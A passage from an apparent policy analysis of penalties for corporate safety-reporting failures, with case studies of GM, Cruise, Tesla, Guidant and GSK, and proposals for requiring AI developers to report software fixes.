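Prosecutors did not have to prove that the switch had killed anybody either. GM acknowledged 15 deaths in crashes where the switch "may have caused or contributed to" the airbags' failure to open, and these deaths surely influenced the size of the settlement. The charges also avoided a legal obstacle that blocked many claims for harm. GM had gone through bankruptcy in 2009, and the new company generally did not inherit liability for earlier crashes, but prosecutors could still charge it for its own silence from 2012 to 2014.

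Under the settlement, a deferred prosecution agreement, GM accepted an independent monitor for three years. Prosecutors credited the company with a swift internal investigation, volunteering documents it could have withheld, and compensating victims. In September 2018 a judge dismissed the charges at the prosecutors' request, as Shepardson (2018) reported for Reuters. By then GM had paid more than $2.6 billion in penalties and settlements over the switch, including $120 million to 49 states.

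GM fired 15 people, including eight executives, but prosecutors charged no individual. Insurance Journal's *Why No GM Employees Have Been Prosecuted for Faulty Ignitions* (2015) gives the reasons offered by Preet Bharara, the US attorney in charge. He said the law forbade car company employees to hide a product's problems from regulators, but not to put a potentially deadly product on the market. Prosecutors also had to show criminal intent, and responsibility for reporting was so diffuse that each person might have had only part of the knowledge. GM's structure made this worse, because the duty to report fell on the company and no employee could notify NHTSA of a defect before the vice presidents had voted.

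### How the fund decided who had died because of the switch

GM put Kenneth Feinberg, a lawyer who had run the September 11 compensation fund, in charge of paying victims. GM set no overall limit on the payments and could not appeal his decisions. Feinberg (2014) told the Senate that the switch had to be the "proximate cause" of a death or injury, the usual legal test. Claimants could support this with the car's recorded data, police reports, photographs or repair records. He rejected any claim where an airbag had opened, because the car must then have had power.

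In practice, the fund's test was looser than a court's. According to the fund's final report, reproduced by Autoblog (2015), the staff did no rigorous engineering analysis of whether the switch had caused a particular injury. They also ignored the driver's conduct, although 61 percent of the successful claims involved speeding, drinking, an unworn seat belt or something similar. The fund also disregarded GM's bankruptcy. Shepardson (2015), in *GM fund approves $594.5 million in ignition claims*, noted that GM had no legal obligation to pay 128 of the 399 claims that the fund approved.

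The fund received 473 claims for deaths and accepted 124, more than eight times the number that GM acknowledged to prosecutors. Neither figure is a reliable count of the people the switch killed. The fund probably paid for some deaths that the switch did not cause, and it may have rejected some of the other 349 claims only because the families lacked records of an old crash. All 124 families accepted the money and gave up the right to sue.

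Plaintiffs who went to court did worse. By September 2016, according to Fortune (2016), GM had won two trials over the switch, and the plaintiffs had dropped another case mid-trial. GM then settled the last two federal test cases. These results exaggerate how hard it is to prove causation, because a company can settle the cases it is most likely to lose, as GM did with the Georgia suit, and fight the others. But they suggest that many of the fund's claimants would have received nothing from a jury.

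The fund therefore paid so many people because GM had agreed not to contest causation in the usual way. GM agreed to this under intense pressure over its failure to disclose the defect, and prosecutors then counted the fund in GM's favor. The threat of punishment for concealment helped victims get money they might not have won by proving harm. Liability for harm also helped investigators, because a suit for damages uncovered the redesign. If the law had allowed only process penalties, the family in Georgia would have had no reason to pay an expert to examine switches, and NHTSA might have learned of the defect even later.

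### Late recalls after 2014

After the scandal, GM stopped leaving part changes to a single person, as Mark Reuss, its head of product development, explained at a briefing covered in WardsAuto's *GM Pledges to Fix Safety ‘Failures,’ But Questions Remain*. Car makers recalled a record number of vehicles in 2014, which suggests that the scandal made them report more. The penalty cap had not yet changed, so it cannot have been the reason.

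In December 2015, Congress tripled the cap to $105 million for a related series of violations, and inflation adjustments had raised it to about $139 million by 2025. For a recall as large as GM's, $105 million is about $48 a car. Congress did not make late reporting a crime. Autoblog (2015) described a Senate bill on knowing and willful safety violations that might have given prosecutors the clearer law they wanted, but the bill never passed.

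Car makers kept reporting late or incompletely. Fiat Chrysler paid $70 million in the winter of 2015–2016 for leaving deaths, injuries and other data out of its early-warning reports. NHTSA's *Civil Penalty Settlements* lists 2020 penalties of $140 million for Hyundai and $70 million for Kia, both for late recalls and inaccurate reports. It also lists a $130 million penalty for the truck maker Volvo Group in 2023. These cases do not show whether late reporting became more or less common, because a regulator that investigates more also finds more violations.

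The announced totals are also higher than what companies pay. Hyundai's initial payment was $54 million, and Kia's was $27 million. NHTSA imposed its largest penalty, $200 million, on Takata, whose defective airbag inflators led to an enormous recall. Takata paid two installments of $10 million and then went bankrupt. NHTSA has since received less than $200,000 from the bankruptcy, so it has collected about a tenth of the penalty.

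Ford agreed to the second-largest penalty, $165 million, in November 2024. NHTSA found that the company had been late to recall cars with faulty rearview cameras and had given inaccurate and incomplete information about recalls. Ford would pay $65 million at once and spend $45 million on improvements, while NHTSA deferred the other $55 million. Ratchet+Wrench's *NHTSA Fines Ford $165M, Orders Overhaul of its Process for Issuing Recalls* recounts that NHTSA contacted Ford about complaints in July 2020, and that a month later Ford presented data showing high failure rates in several models. Ford disputed NHTSA's findings but accepted the order. The penalty was almost five times what GM had paid NHTSA, although it concerned a faulty camera and NHTSA did not have to prove that anybody was hurt. Ford must also build a system that tracks components by each car's identification number, which would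 have let GM's investigators look up which cars had the old switch.

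## Cruise robotaxi: an incomplete crash report

Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On October 2, 2023, one of them hit a pedestrian, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise reported the crash to NHTSA the next day but left out the dragging. In 2024 it settled with NHTSA and federal prosecutors over its incomplete reports, and it paid $2 million in federal fines. California had already suspended its permit to run cars without drivers, which was a bigger loss than the fines.

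### What Cruise left out

According to NHTSA's consent order with Cruise, a hit-and-run driver struck the woman in the next lane and threw her into the Cruise car's path. The car braked but hit her, and she fell underneath it. The U.S. Attorney's Office reported in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* that the car did not detect her there and tried to pull over.

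The next morning, Cruise employees told NHTSA about the crash on a video call without mentioning the dragging. They tried to show a video that included it, but technical problems kept that part from playing. Cruise gave NHTSA the full video that day and also filed its written report. NHTSA's form asked for a description of events before, during and after the crash, but Cruise's account ended where the car first stopped. A second report on October 11 also left out the dragging, and Cruise did not add it until November 3.

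Cruise's best defense is that it sent the regulator video of the dragging, which a company trying to hide it would hardly have done. SFist (2024) quotes NHTSA as saying that it discovered the omission by watching video it had requested. In the reporting model, the chance of discovery was close to 100 percent, so hiding the dragging made little financial sense. Still, NHTSA uses the written reports to decide which crashes to examine more closely, and Cruise could hardly blame haste for leaving the dragging out again eight days later. Prosecutors charged Cruise with providing a false record with the intent to impede, obstruct or influence the investigation. Cruise admitted the charge, though in a settlement that spared it a trial.

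Cruise also told NHTSA that it had conducted a reasonable, good-faith review of its past reports. The review covered only reports on other crashes, so it was not a defense of the October omission. Cruise added details to four of those reports, all about low-speed crashes in which nobody died or was severely injured. The review counts in favor of Cruise's later conduct, but it also showed that reports other than the October ones had been incomplete.

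### The Standing General Order

Cruise had to report the crash under Standing General Order 2021-01, which NHTSA issued in June 2021. The order binds the car makers, equipment makers and operators that NHTSA names in it. It covers *automated driving systems*, which can do all of the driving under at least some conditions. It also covers *Level 2* systems, such as Tesla's Autopilot, which can steer and control the car's speed at the same time but require a human driver to pay attention throughout.

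A company must report a crash on a public road if the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before it and the crash involved a death, a trip to the hospital, an airbag deployment, or a collision with a pedestrian or cyclist. The company must report even if its software was not to blame, so Cruise had to report the October crash although a human driver had started it. Injuries can therefore trigger the duty to report without raising the causation problem.

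The order also makes it harder to dispute when a company knew. GM could delay its deadline for reporting the ignition switch by delaying its decision that the switch was unsafe. Under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), the current version, the reporting period starts when a company receives information about a crash from any source and in any form, including a news story or a lawsuit, even if the company has not verified it.

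NHTSA relaxed several of the deadlines in this version, which took effect on June 16, 2025.

| Type of crash or information | Earlier rule | Rule since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, or a pedestrian or cyclist struck | Report in one day, update on the tenth day | Report in five days |
| Airbag deployment, with none of the above | Report in five days | Report in five days |
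| Car towed away, with none of the above | Report in five days | Report in five days for automated driving systems, no report for Level 2 |
| Any other crash of an automated driving system | Monthly report | Monthly report for certain property damage, such as damage above $1,000 |
| New information about a reported crash | Update the next month if it is material | Update the next month if it concerns certain items, including the written account |

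NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explains that the one-day deadline forced companies to keep staff available on weekends and holidays, while the agency's own follow-up often did not start for several days. Most companies also contacted the agency directly about especially noteworthy crashes. NHTSA estimates that companies now spend 19,208 hours a year on these reports, down from 31,319. The longer deadline probably does little harm. Cruise had all the facts on the first day, and four more days would not have made its report more honest.

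The order now runs until April 2028, and Mondaq describes an NHTSA plan to make it permanent. Some people had expected the new administration to repeal the order in 2025, according to Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*.

### The fines and the permit

| Sanction or payment | Cost to Cruise | What the other side had to show |
|---|---|---|
| California permit suspension, October 2023 | Its driverless service | The cars were a danger to the public |
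| California utilities commission | A possible $1.5 million; Cruise offered $75,000 | Cruise left out key details of the crash |
| NHTSA consent order, September 2024 | $1.5 million and two years of extra reporting | Required information was missing from the reports |
| Settlement with prosecutors, November 2024 | $500,000 and three years of conditions | At a trial: Cruise filed a false record and meant to influence the investigation |
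| Settlement with the pedestrian | Reportedly several million dollars | At a trial: Cruise was at fault for at least some of her injuries |

NHTSA's fine was small, but it was not especially lenient. The law sets a maximum fine per violation per day, which was $27,874 in 2025 and slightly lower in 2023. Cruise left its first report uncorrected for 31 days and its second for 23. At the 2025 rate, those 54 days come to about $1.5 million, almost exactly what Cruise paid. NHTSA did not explain how it set the amount, so the match may be a coincidence. Even so, a daily maximum produces a small fine when a company corrects a serious omission within a month.

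The extra reporting requirements might have been more useful than the fine. Every 90 days, Cruise had to tell NHTSA how far its cars had driven, which traffic laws they had broken and what material changes it had made to their software. A similar duty to report material changes would have covered GM's redesigned ignition switch. But Cruise went out of business within four months of the consent order, so NHTSA had little time to use the reports.

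The criminal fine was a third of NHTSA's, although prosecutors would have had to prove intent. Like GM, Cruise got a deferred prosecution agreement. Prosecutors gave it credit for publishing the findings of an internal investigation, making witnesses available and sharing some documents it could have withheld. The employees it held responsible had also left. However, Cruise offered to cooperate only after it learned the government was investigating. On Kaplow and Shavell's reasoning, a company that comes forward that late should get only a small discount.

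The utilities commission's case was about the same omission. Fortune (2024) reported in January that Cruise might have to pay $1.5 million and had offered $75,000. Even if the commission had collected the full $1.5 million, the three fines would have totaled $3.5 million.

The suspension hurt Cruise far more than the fines did. The utilities commission had only recently allowed it to carry paying passengers without a driver, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*. After California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended its permit, Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide. Within months it had replaced its leaders and laid off about a quarter of its workforce. By January 2025 it had no business left. GM had other reasons to give up on robotaxis, which were expensive to develop. But Cruise could have paid the fines and kept operating, while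 without a permit it could not carry passengers in San Francisco.

Unlike a fine, a permit suspension has no statutory maximum on what it costs the company, and the state can impose it quickly. California acted in the same month as the crash, while NHTSA took almost a year to settle over the reports. California also had to prove only that the cars were too dangerous to keep on the road, not what had caused the pedestrian's injuries.

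It is less clear that the suspension punished Cruise for its silence. Fortune reported that California regulators said the cars posed a danger to public safety, and a car that drags a pedestrian is dangerous whether or not its owner admits it. But Cruise had also kept information from the state. According to CleanTechnica's *Cruise And Its Parent Company, General Motors, Must Pay $1.5 Million Penalty*, the video regulators first saw ended when the car first stopped.

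The reason for the suspension affects whether the next company in Cruise's position will report fully. If the state would have suspended the permit anyway, the loss is part of R, the cost of reporting, and the threat of it discourages companies from reporting. If the state would have let an honest company keep operating, or return to the road sooner, the loss is part of C, the penalty for not reporting, and encourages companies to report. A regulator that wants reports should therefore announce in advance how much better it will treat companies that make them. California's decision combined the two reasons, so other companies could not tell how much better Cruise would have fared by being honest.

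Suspension also stops a whole service, including the parts that work well, and a regulator may hesitate to use it once many people depend on that service. It works only where a company needs permission to operate, which chatbot developers in the United States generally do not need.

### Why the harm was harder to prove

Cruise had good grounds to deny causing the crash. Another driver hit the woman first and fled. Local News Matters (2024) reported that she had been crossing against a red light. The Cruise car braked before it hit her. E&E News' *Cruise pays fine, avoids criminal case for automated vehicle accident* states that Cruise's car did not cause the accident.

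The dragging, which Cruise left out, was the only part of the crash that it could not easily blame on anyone else. The other driver had left, the woman was trapped, and the car moved because its software misjudged the situation. When Cruise recalled its cars in November 2023, it acknowledged that the car would have stayed where it was with the updated software.

Even so, a court would have had to work out which injuries came from the first car, which from the impact with the Cruise car and which from the dragging. NHTSA and the prosecutors could ignore that question. NHTSA only had to compare the report with the video, while the prosecutors had to do that and show intent.

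But the pedestrian reportedly received more than the two federal fines combined, so the threat of liability for harm was real. She had a stronger case than most people injured by AI systems. One company had built the driving software and operated the car, a camera had recorded the crash, and the company had said that different software would have prevented the dragging. A patient harmed by an AI agent that several firms had assembled would probably have none of these advantages.

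NHTSA never finished its own inquiry into whether the cars were safe. It opened a defect investigation on October 16, 2023, after two crash reports and two public accounts of Cruise cars that came too close to people in crosswalks. One of the crash reports was about the October 2 crash, so even an incomplete report helped start the investigation. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), investigators reviewed 2,759 incidents that Cruise had identified. Of these, 1,113 involved a conflict with a pedestrian, five ended in a collision and three caused injuries. In all five collisions, the car had tried to avoid the person.

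NHTSA opened the investigation to find out whether Cruise's cars were careful enough around pedestrians. It closed the investigation in January 2025 because Cruise had recalled all 950 cars and shut down, but it never answered that question. The recall corrected only what the cars did after a collision. NHTSA had settled the reporting case four months before closing the investigation.

### Tesla's late crash reports

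Cruise filed its report on time but left something out, while Tesla's case involves late reports on a much larger scale. In August 2025, the same month a jury held Tesla liable for the 2019 Autopilot crash, NHTSA (2025) opened an inquiry into Tesla reports that had arrived several months or more after the crashes. Most were due within one or five days of Tesla learning of the crash. Tesla attributed the delays to a data collection problem that it said it had fixed.

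NHTSA followed up in September with the first version of its *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), which listed 123 reports that might be late. NHTSA wanted to know when Tesla first had notice of each crash, which of its systems had failed and whether it had left out crashes that customers had told it about. In a revised letter in October, NHTSA cited a newspaper article about a crash that killed four people and asked why Tesla had not reported it.

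Tesla's potential fine is much larger than Cruise's. If all 123 reports were late and NHTSA treated them as one series of violations, the daily fines would reach the legal maximum of about $139 million in 41 days. But the deadline is counted from the day a company receives information about a crash, and that day is hard to establish given Tesla's explanation. If a car sent crash data that nobody at Tesla looked at, Tesla had arguably received the information, since the order covers electronic reports from vehicles. If a faulty part kept the car from sending anything, Tesla may not have known about the crash until much later. NHTSA asked about both possibilities.

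A company that can avoid a deadline because its own monitoring failed has less reason to maintain that monitoring. Pfaff and Sanchirico found the same problem with companies that do not audit themselves. NHTSA could reduce it by requiring car makers to check regularly that crash data is arriving, and by penalizing those that fail to check, whatever they knew about a particular crash.

Tesla answered on November 21, 2025. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025), Tesla asked NHTSA to keep the marked parts of the answer secret forever, partly because they would show competitors how Tesla finds and investigates incidents. Proving that a report was late is simple in principle, but by December 2026, more than a year later, NHTSA had apparently announced neither a penalty nor the end of the inquiry.

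Outsiders can do little to check Tesla's reports in the meantime. The Standing General Order lets companies claim confidentiality for the system's version, whether the car was in conditions the system was designed for, and the written account of the crash. *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla redacts all three in virtually every report, while GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact almost none of their written accounts. Tesla files about 85 percent of the industry's reports on Level 2 systems. Lambert thinks this is partly because its customers drive the most miles with such systems.

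Journalists at Lambert's publication, Electrek, have started matching the redacted reports to local news about fatal crashes by city, time and type of car. They can then identify crashes in which a driver-assistance system was on but which the press had covered as ordinary accidents. The matching doesn't help them find an omission like Cruise's, because only NHTSA can read what Tesla wrote about the crash.

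## Guidant and GlaxoSmithKline: an unreported device fix and withheld drug data

No rule clearly required GM to tell NHTSA about its redesigned ignition switch. U.S. medical device makers, however, must report their repairs, and in 2010 the defibrillator maker Guidant pleaded guilty to breaching that duty. Two years later, the drug company GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) pleaded guilty to omitting safety data on its diabetes drug Avandia from reports to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates both industries. Each company paid more than $240 million for its reporting offenses, and prosecutors did not have to prove in either case that the product had hurt a patient.

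### The short circuit

An implanted defibrillator monitors the heart and delivers an electric shock if the rhythm becomes dangerous. In 2002 Guidant discovered that its Ventak Prizm 2 DR model could short-circuit, sending the current back into the device instead of to the heart. The short circuit happened only when the device was charging or firing, so a doctor was unlikely to find the flaw at a checkup.

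Guidant changed how it made the Prizm in April 2002, and in November it added an insulating sleeve to a tube in the device. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2010), there were no reports of the fault in any Prizm made after the November change. But Guidant kept selling the older devices. Myerburg, Apostolakis and colleagues found in *Report of the Independent Panel of Guidant Corporation* (2006) that doctors implanted more than 4,000 of them in about a year after the company corrected the fault. Guidant shipped about 1,300 of these from its own stock, and the rest were already with its sales staff or in hospitals.

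Guidant found a similar fault in a second model, the Contak Renewal, where a high-voltage wire touched the part that generates the shock. The Renewal beeped when something was wrong, but the warning on the doctor's screen indicated a problem with the leads, the wires that run to the heart. In the summer of 2004 a doctor in Spain saw this warning, tested the leads, found nothing wrong and sent the patient home. The patient died about a week later when the device failed.

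On August 26, 2004, Guidant stopped shipping the old Renewals but left 283 on sale in the field and another 85 on consignment. In January 2005, a company committee considered withdrawing them. It noted that by the time the failure statistics were conclusive, doctors would have implanted most of the old devices, "making the issue of pre-implant recall moot".

By March 2005 Guidant knew of twelve short circuits in Renewals. It sent doctors a "product update" with better instructions for the warning screen, but the update did not mention the flaw, the death in Spain or the other failures. Guidant did not send the FDA a copy.

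That same month a 21-year-old student, Joshua Oukrop, died when his Prizm short-circuited. His doctors learned from Guidant that the model had a history of such failures and urged the company to warn other doctors. Guidant declined, Meier (2005) reported in *Citing Flaws, Maker Recalls Heart Devices*. The company wrote to doctors only in late May, when the *New York Times* was about to publish an article on the Prizm. On June 17 it recalled about 29,000 Prizms and Renewals, and the FDA put the recall in its most serious class.

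Guidant argued in its defense that a warning would lead patients to have working devices replaced, and that the surgery was riskier than the flaw. The company put the Renewal's failure rate at 0.09 percent and expected it to rise to between 0.2 and 0.6 percent. Another manufacturer, Medtronic, had warned doctors that February about a battery fault that might eventually affect 0.2 to 1.5 percent of one model. By June, 15 percent of the patients with that model had had it replaced, so Guidant's worry was reasonable. But it applied only to devices already in patients, and hospitals could have returned unused older Renewals without putting anyone at risk.

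### Reporting a correction

Under *Reports of corrections and removals*, an FDA rule in the Code of Federal Regulations dating from 1997, a manufacturer that begins correcting a device to reduce a risk to health must send the FDA a written report within ten working days. The report must describe what led to the correction, any injuries, the number of devices affected and who received them. It must also include copies of what the company told its customers, so the FDA can check whether people using the old version know about the problem.

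The definition of a correction in the Code of Federal Regulations' *General Provisions* covers repairing, modifying, adjusting, relabeling or inspecting a device without removing it from where it is used. New instructions count as relabeling, so Guidant should have reported its product update to the FDA.

The sleeve on the Prizm came under a different rule, because Guidant added it only to new devices. A manufacturer needed the FDA's approval before making a change that affected the safety or effectiveness of a device like this one, but it could list lesser changes afterward in an annual report. Guidant listed the sleeve in its August 2003 report and stated that the change did not affect the device's performance, which it later admitted was false.

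A duty to report repairs avoids much of the argument over when a company knew about a fault. A company that has begun a repair has already decided that something needs repairing, and its production records usually show when the repair began. Guidant's engineers opened an inquiry into the Prizm failures in May 2002, closed it in April 2003 and reopened it in November 2004, after 21 failures. The chief medical officer of the defibrillator division did not know about the problem while the responsible committees were discussing it. A regulator could easily establish when the factory started fitting sleeves, whereas it could spend years establishing what Guidant as a company knew on a given day.

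The company can still dispute the purpose of the repair. A panel made up of Myerburg and colleagues found that Guidant reported individual malfunctions to the FDA but regarded changes that lowered an already low failure rate as "continuous improvement", not as the correction of a defect. Employees who think this way may leave a safety repair out of a report without intending to deceive. The panel was not entirely neutral, since Guidant had set it up and supplied its documents. It concluded in 2006 that Guidant had told the FDA about the defects as the regulations required, but four years later the company pleaded guilty to misreporting one repair and failing to report another. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Medical Device Manufacturer Guidant Sentenced for Failure to Report Defibrillator Safety Problems* summarizes the prosecutors' harsher account, in which Guidant had a strategy for reducing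 the danger without alarming the FDA and falsely told the agency that changes to the Renewal were not meant to correct dangerous flaws.

### A $296 million penalty for offenses without victims

Prosecutors charged Guidant in February 2010 with two misdemeanors, one for the false statement about the sleeve and one for not reporting the product update. Guidant pleaded guilty in April and agreed to a fine of $253,962,251 and a forfeiture of $42,079,675, about $296 million in total.

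Judge Donovan Frank rejected the deal three weeks later. He objected that it did not put the company on probation and that nobody had properly explained where the money would go. Prosecutors had argued that probation was pointless because Guidant, which Boston Scientific had bought in 2006, no longer did business. The judge replied that a company should not escape probation by changing its corporate form, which Guidant had done less than two weeks before the charges. Two doctors who had treated Oukrop had also urged him to reject the deal, since Boston Scientific's shareholders would pay the whole fine. In January 2011 he accepted the same sum with three years of probation, during which Guidant had to file quarterly reports and let inspectors examine its records without notice.

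The patients' lawyers had asked for restitution, but the judge held that nobody qualified because he could count only harm that the two offenses had directly caused. The 2003 statement misdescribed a change that had made the Prizm safer. The 2005 update had reached the doctors who needed it, and the offense was only that Guidant did not send the FDA a copy. The court added that Guidant's motives did not affect whether anybody was a victim of the false statement. An accurate report in 2003 might have led the FDA to stop doctors from implanting the remaining old devices, but the prosecutors did not need to prove that the FDA would have done so.

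The fine could be so large because federal law allows a criminal fine of up to twice what the offender gained or others lost. As many as 20,146 Americans may have received a Prizm or a Renewal between late 2002 and the recall, so Guidant paid at least $14,700 for each of them, compared with the $16 per car that GM paid NHTSA. At trial, though, prosecutors would have had to show how much Guidant earned from a misleading report, which might have been almost as hard as showing whom the report had hurt. They did not have to show this because Guidant agreed to the figure.

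Guidant reportedly paid 8,550 plaintiffs $240 million in a confidential settlement, or about $28,000 each, according to DOTmed News' *Judge Considers Guidant's $296 Million Guilty Plea*. That is about as much as the fine, excluding the forfeiture. In 2013, Boston Scientific and its subsidiaries paid another $30 million to settle allegations over the sale of the old stock for Medicare patients, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Boston Scientific and Subsidiaries to Pay $30 Million*. No court tested those allegations. Selling devices with a known flaw was arguably the worst thing Guidant did, but the government collected about a tenth as much for it as for the reporting offenses.

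Deaths from the flaw would have been hard to count. Prosecutors cited 13 reported deaths associated with the failures, according to Pharmaceutical Processing World. The true number could be higher, because people with defibrillators have serious heart disease and a sudden death may not raise suspicion about the device. Doctors often hear of a death only after the burial, and the manufacturer has no right to the device. Even when engineers examined one, the cause could be unclear. Guidant analyzed the Spanish patient's Renewal and blamed a random manufacturing error rather than the design, and the FDA agreed to leave the case out of the forecasts of future failures. Guidant nevertheless admitted in court that this was the first reported death from the Renewal's short-circuit flaw, and its guilt did not depend on which explanation was right.

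### Avandia: a fine for missing data while the risk stayed in dispute

Researchers disagreed about whether Avandia was dangerous at all. In 2007 Steven Nissen and Kathy Wolski published a meta-analysis that combined the results of 42 trials of the drug. They found that the odds of a heart attack were 43 percent higher for patients on Avandia than for those in the comparison groups (an odds ratio of 1.43). The 95 percent confidence interval ran from 1.03 to 1.98, so the data were compatible with anything from almost no added risk to nearly double the odds.

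Even a patient who accepted this estimate would have had trouble proving in court that Avandia caused their heart attack. Heart attacks were rare in the trials, so the odds ratio is close to the risk ratio. If Avandia raises the risk by a factor of 1.43, then out of every 143 heart attacks among people taking it, about 100 would have happened anyway. On this simple calculation, the chance that the drug caused a particular patient's heart attack is 43 in 143, or 30 percent. At the top of the interval it is 49.5 percent, just short of "more likely than not". A patient would have needed other evidence, such as an unusually low risk before taking the drug.

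The FDA added warnings about heart failure and heart attack to Avandia's label and later restricted the drug, and European regulators took it off the market. Outside researchers then re-examined the records of a large GSK-sponsored trial. According to the Corporate Research Project's *GlaxoSmithKline*, an FDA advisory panel called for easing the restrictions in mid-2013. The FDA did so that November, having concluded that the trial showed no higher risk of heart attack than with standard diabetes drugs. Some critics were not persuaded, partly because the doctors and patients in the trial had known who was taking Avandia.

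GSK had pleaded guilty more than a year before the FDA changed its mind. The U.S. Department of Justice's *GlaxoSmithKline Pleads Guilty and is Sentenced to Pay One Billion Dollars* (2012) gives the fine for the Avandia count as $242,612,800. Between 2001 and 2007, the company had left data out of the annual reports that the FDA uses to spot safety trends, including data from two studies undertaken because European regulators were worried about the drug's effects on the heart. The re-examined trial would have given GSK a good defense against a charge of causing heart attacks, but it was no defense to a charge of filing incomplete reports.

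The fine was about 8 percent of GSK's $3 billion settlement, most of which concerned other drugs. The company paid a further $657 million over claims that it had misled doctors about Avandia's safety and so caused government health programs to pay for prescriptions. The U.S. Department of Justice's *GlaxoSmithKline to Plead Guilty and Pay $3 Billion to Resolve Fraud Allegations* describes these civil claims as allegations only. Insurers brought similar claims, alleging that they had overpaid for Avandia because GSK did not disclose its risks. GSK was still fighting them in 2016, when it asked the Supreme Court to hear the case in Gussack, Vale and colleagues' *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2016).

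The importance of the missing data is open to question. An FDA inspection found that GSK had omitted 11 studies from its annual reports but disclosed them to the agency in other ways, according to PharmaTimes' *FDA hits GSK with warning letter over Avandia study data*. GSK had not reported another nine at all until September 2007, months after the meta-analysis. In the Environmental News Network's *U.S. FDA says Glaxo failed to report Avandia data*, a GSK spokeswoman called the omissions "inadvertent" and said the information raised no new safety concerns. According to In Vivo Blog (2008), the FDA itself seemed to see mistakes rather than concealment. The agency complained that GSK did not know enough about its own studies to report them properly.

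If so, $242.6 million was a large fine for bad filing. The parties negotiated three criminal counts and several civil claims together, so nobody can tell what the Avandia count would have cost by itself, and suspicion about the heart attacks may well have raised the figure. With any process penalty, a government that suspects a serious harm but cannot prove it may punish the harm through a larger fine, and the company never gets to contest the suspicion. But a company that loses track of its own safety studies is dangerous even if it means well. GSK also agreed to publish all its studies on humans, including those with bad results, and to have its board certify every year that its compliance program worked. Those promises addressed the cause of the omissions more directly than the fine did.

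### Which software fixes a company should have to report

After Guidant corrected the design, the old Prizms still existed as evidence. When one failed, doctors could remove it and engineers could take it apart. An AI developer that updates a model on its own servers replaces the faulty version everywhere at once. This is a better repair than Guidant's because no customer is left with the old version, but it also removes the evidence unless the developer has kept a copy. In the pharmacy case, the change of March 9 protected every later customer, but it meant that an investigator who tested the agent in April would find nothing wrong with it.

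A law should not make the developer wait before repairing such a fault. The FDA's correction rule sensibly has the company act first and report within ten working days. For software, the law would also have to require the developer to keep a working copy of the old version, with its settings and logs, so that investigators could run it again. Keeping only the model would not be enough if the fault came from an instruction or a connected database.

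Regulators also have reason to want prompt reports because a fix can be wrong. The devices Guidant recalled in June 2005 included defibrillators with a software error that could leave them stuck in one function. Guidant told doctors how to reprogram them until a permanent correction was ready, but later found that one of the recommended settings could make the problem worse and had to issue a second, more serious recall.

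It is difficult to decide which updates a reporting rule should cover. The FDA rule depends on whether a company acts to reduce a risk to health, and its definition of that risk includes temporary harm and cases where serious harm is only a remote possibility. For AI, this would cover far too many updates, because developers constantly train their models to give fewer dangerous answers and almost any new version reduces some risk. The same wording could also miss updates that should be reported if companies, like Guidant, described their repairs as improvements in quality.

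A narrower trigger would be an update to a released system that corrects a specific fault the developer has identified, where the fault could cause serious injury or loss. It should not matter whether anybody has been hurt yet or what the developer calls the update. Applied to the pharmacy agent, the test would give these results:

| Update | Report it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The agent stops merging the files of customers with similar names | Yes | The developer knew of the fault, which could cause an overdose |
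| Pharmacists receive a new instruction to check names, and the software stays the same | Yes | The instruction addresses the same fault, as Guidant's product update did |
| A new base model replaces the old one and also ends the merging | Yes, if the developer knew of the fault | Otherwise a company could hide a repair inside a larger release |
| General training makes the agent more cautious about doses | No, unless it responds to a particular failure | There is no identified fault to describe |
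| The agent runs faster or has a new screen layout | No | Safety is unaffected |
| The developer corrects the merging before releasing the agent | No | No customer used the faulty version |

The last two exclusions have close parallels in the Code of Federal Regulations. It exempts quality improvements that do not reduce a health risk, and corrections to products that have not left the manufacturer's control. It also exempts routine servicing, but does not count identical repairs to many units as routine. The servicing exemption would need different wording for software, where every update makes the same change to many copies. A safety repair also should not count as routine just because it ships on a fixed release schedule.

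Some updates will be hard to classify. The FDA rule addresses this by requiring a device maker that decides not to report a correction to write down why, have a designated person review the decision, and keep the record for two years beyond the expected life of the device. FDA inspectors can ask to see the record. An AI regulator with the same power could compare a developer's list of unreported updates with the complaints it received in the preceding weeks. If twenty pharmacies complained about merged files and the next update is listed as a change to "data handling", the inspector can ask whether the update was meant to fix the merging. Proving that the written reason was false would still take work, but much less than proving that the agent caused a particular hemorrhage.

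Developers would worry that plaintiffs might use each report as an admission of fault. The Code of Federal Regulations lets a device maker report a correction while denying that the device caused any injury, and an AI law could include the same clause. That would reduce the legal risk of reporting a little, though a victim's lawyer would still learn from the report where to look for evidence. A published description of a security repair could also help attackers find customers who have not installed it, so the regulator might have to withhold the details for a few weeks while warning those customers directly.

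A rule of this kind cannot cover a repair the developer does not know it has made. Retraining a model changes its behavior in many ways at once and may remove a dangerous fault before anybody notices it. The developer then has nothing to report, but if it has kept the old version, investigators can still find the fault when a victim comes forward.

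## Trial results and side-effect reports: duties that were rarely enforced

Prosecutors made Guidant and GSK pay for their reporting failures, but most drug and device companies that miss a reporting deadline face no court action. The clearest example is a US law requiring sponsors to publish clinical trial results, which they have broken thousands of times since 2018. By mid-2026 the FDA had not fined any of them.

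### The duty to post trial results

The Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 requires the sponsors of certain trials to post their results on a public website, ClinicalTrials.gov. The sponsor, which is the company, university or agency in charge of the trial, has one year from the day researchers take the last measurement of the trial's main outcome. Without such a duty, sponsors tend to publish their successes and not their failures, so doctors think a drug is better than it is. Sponsors and researchers disagreed for years about which trials the law covered. A rule that took effect in January 2017 settled the question, and the first results under it were due a year later.

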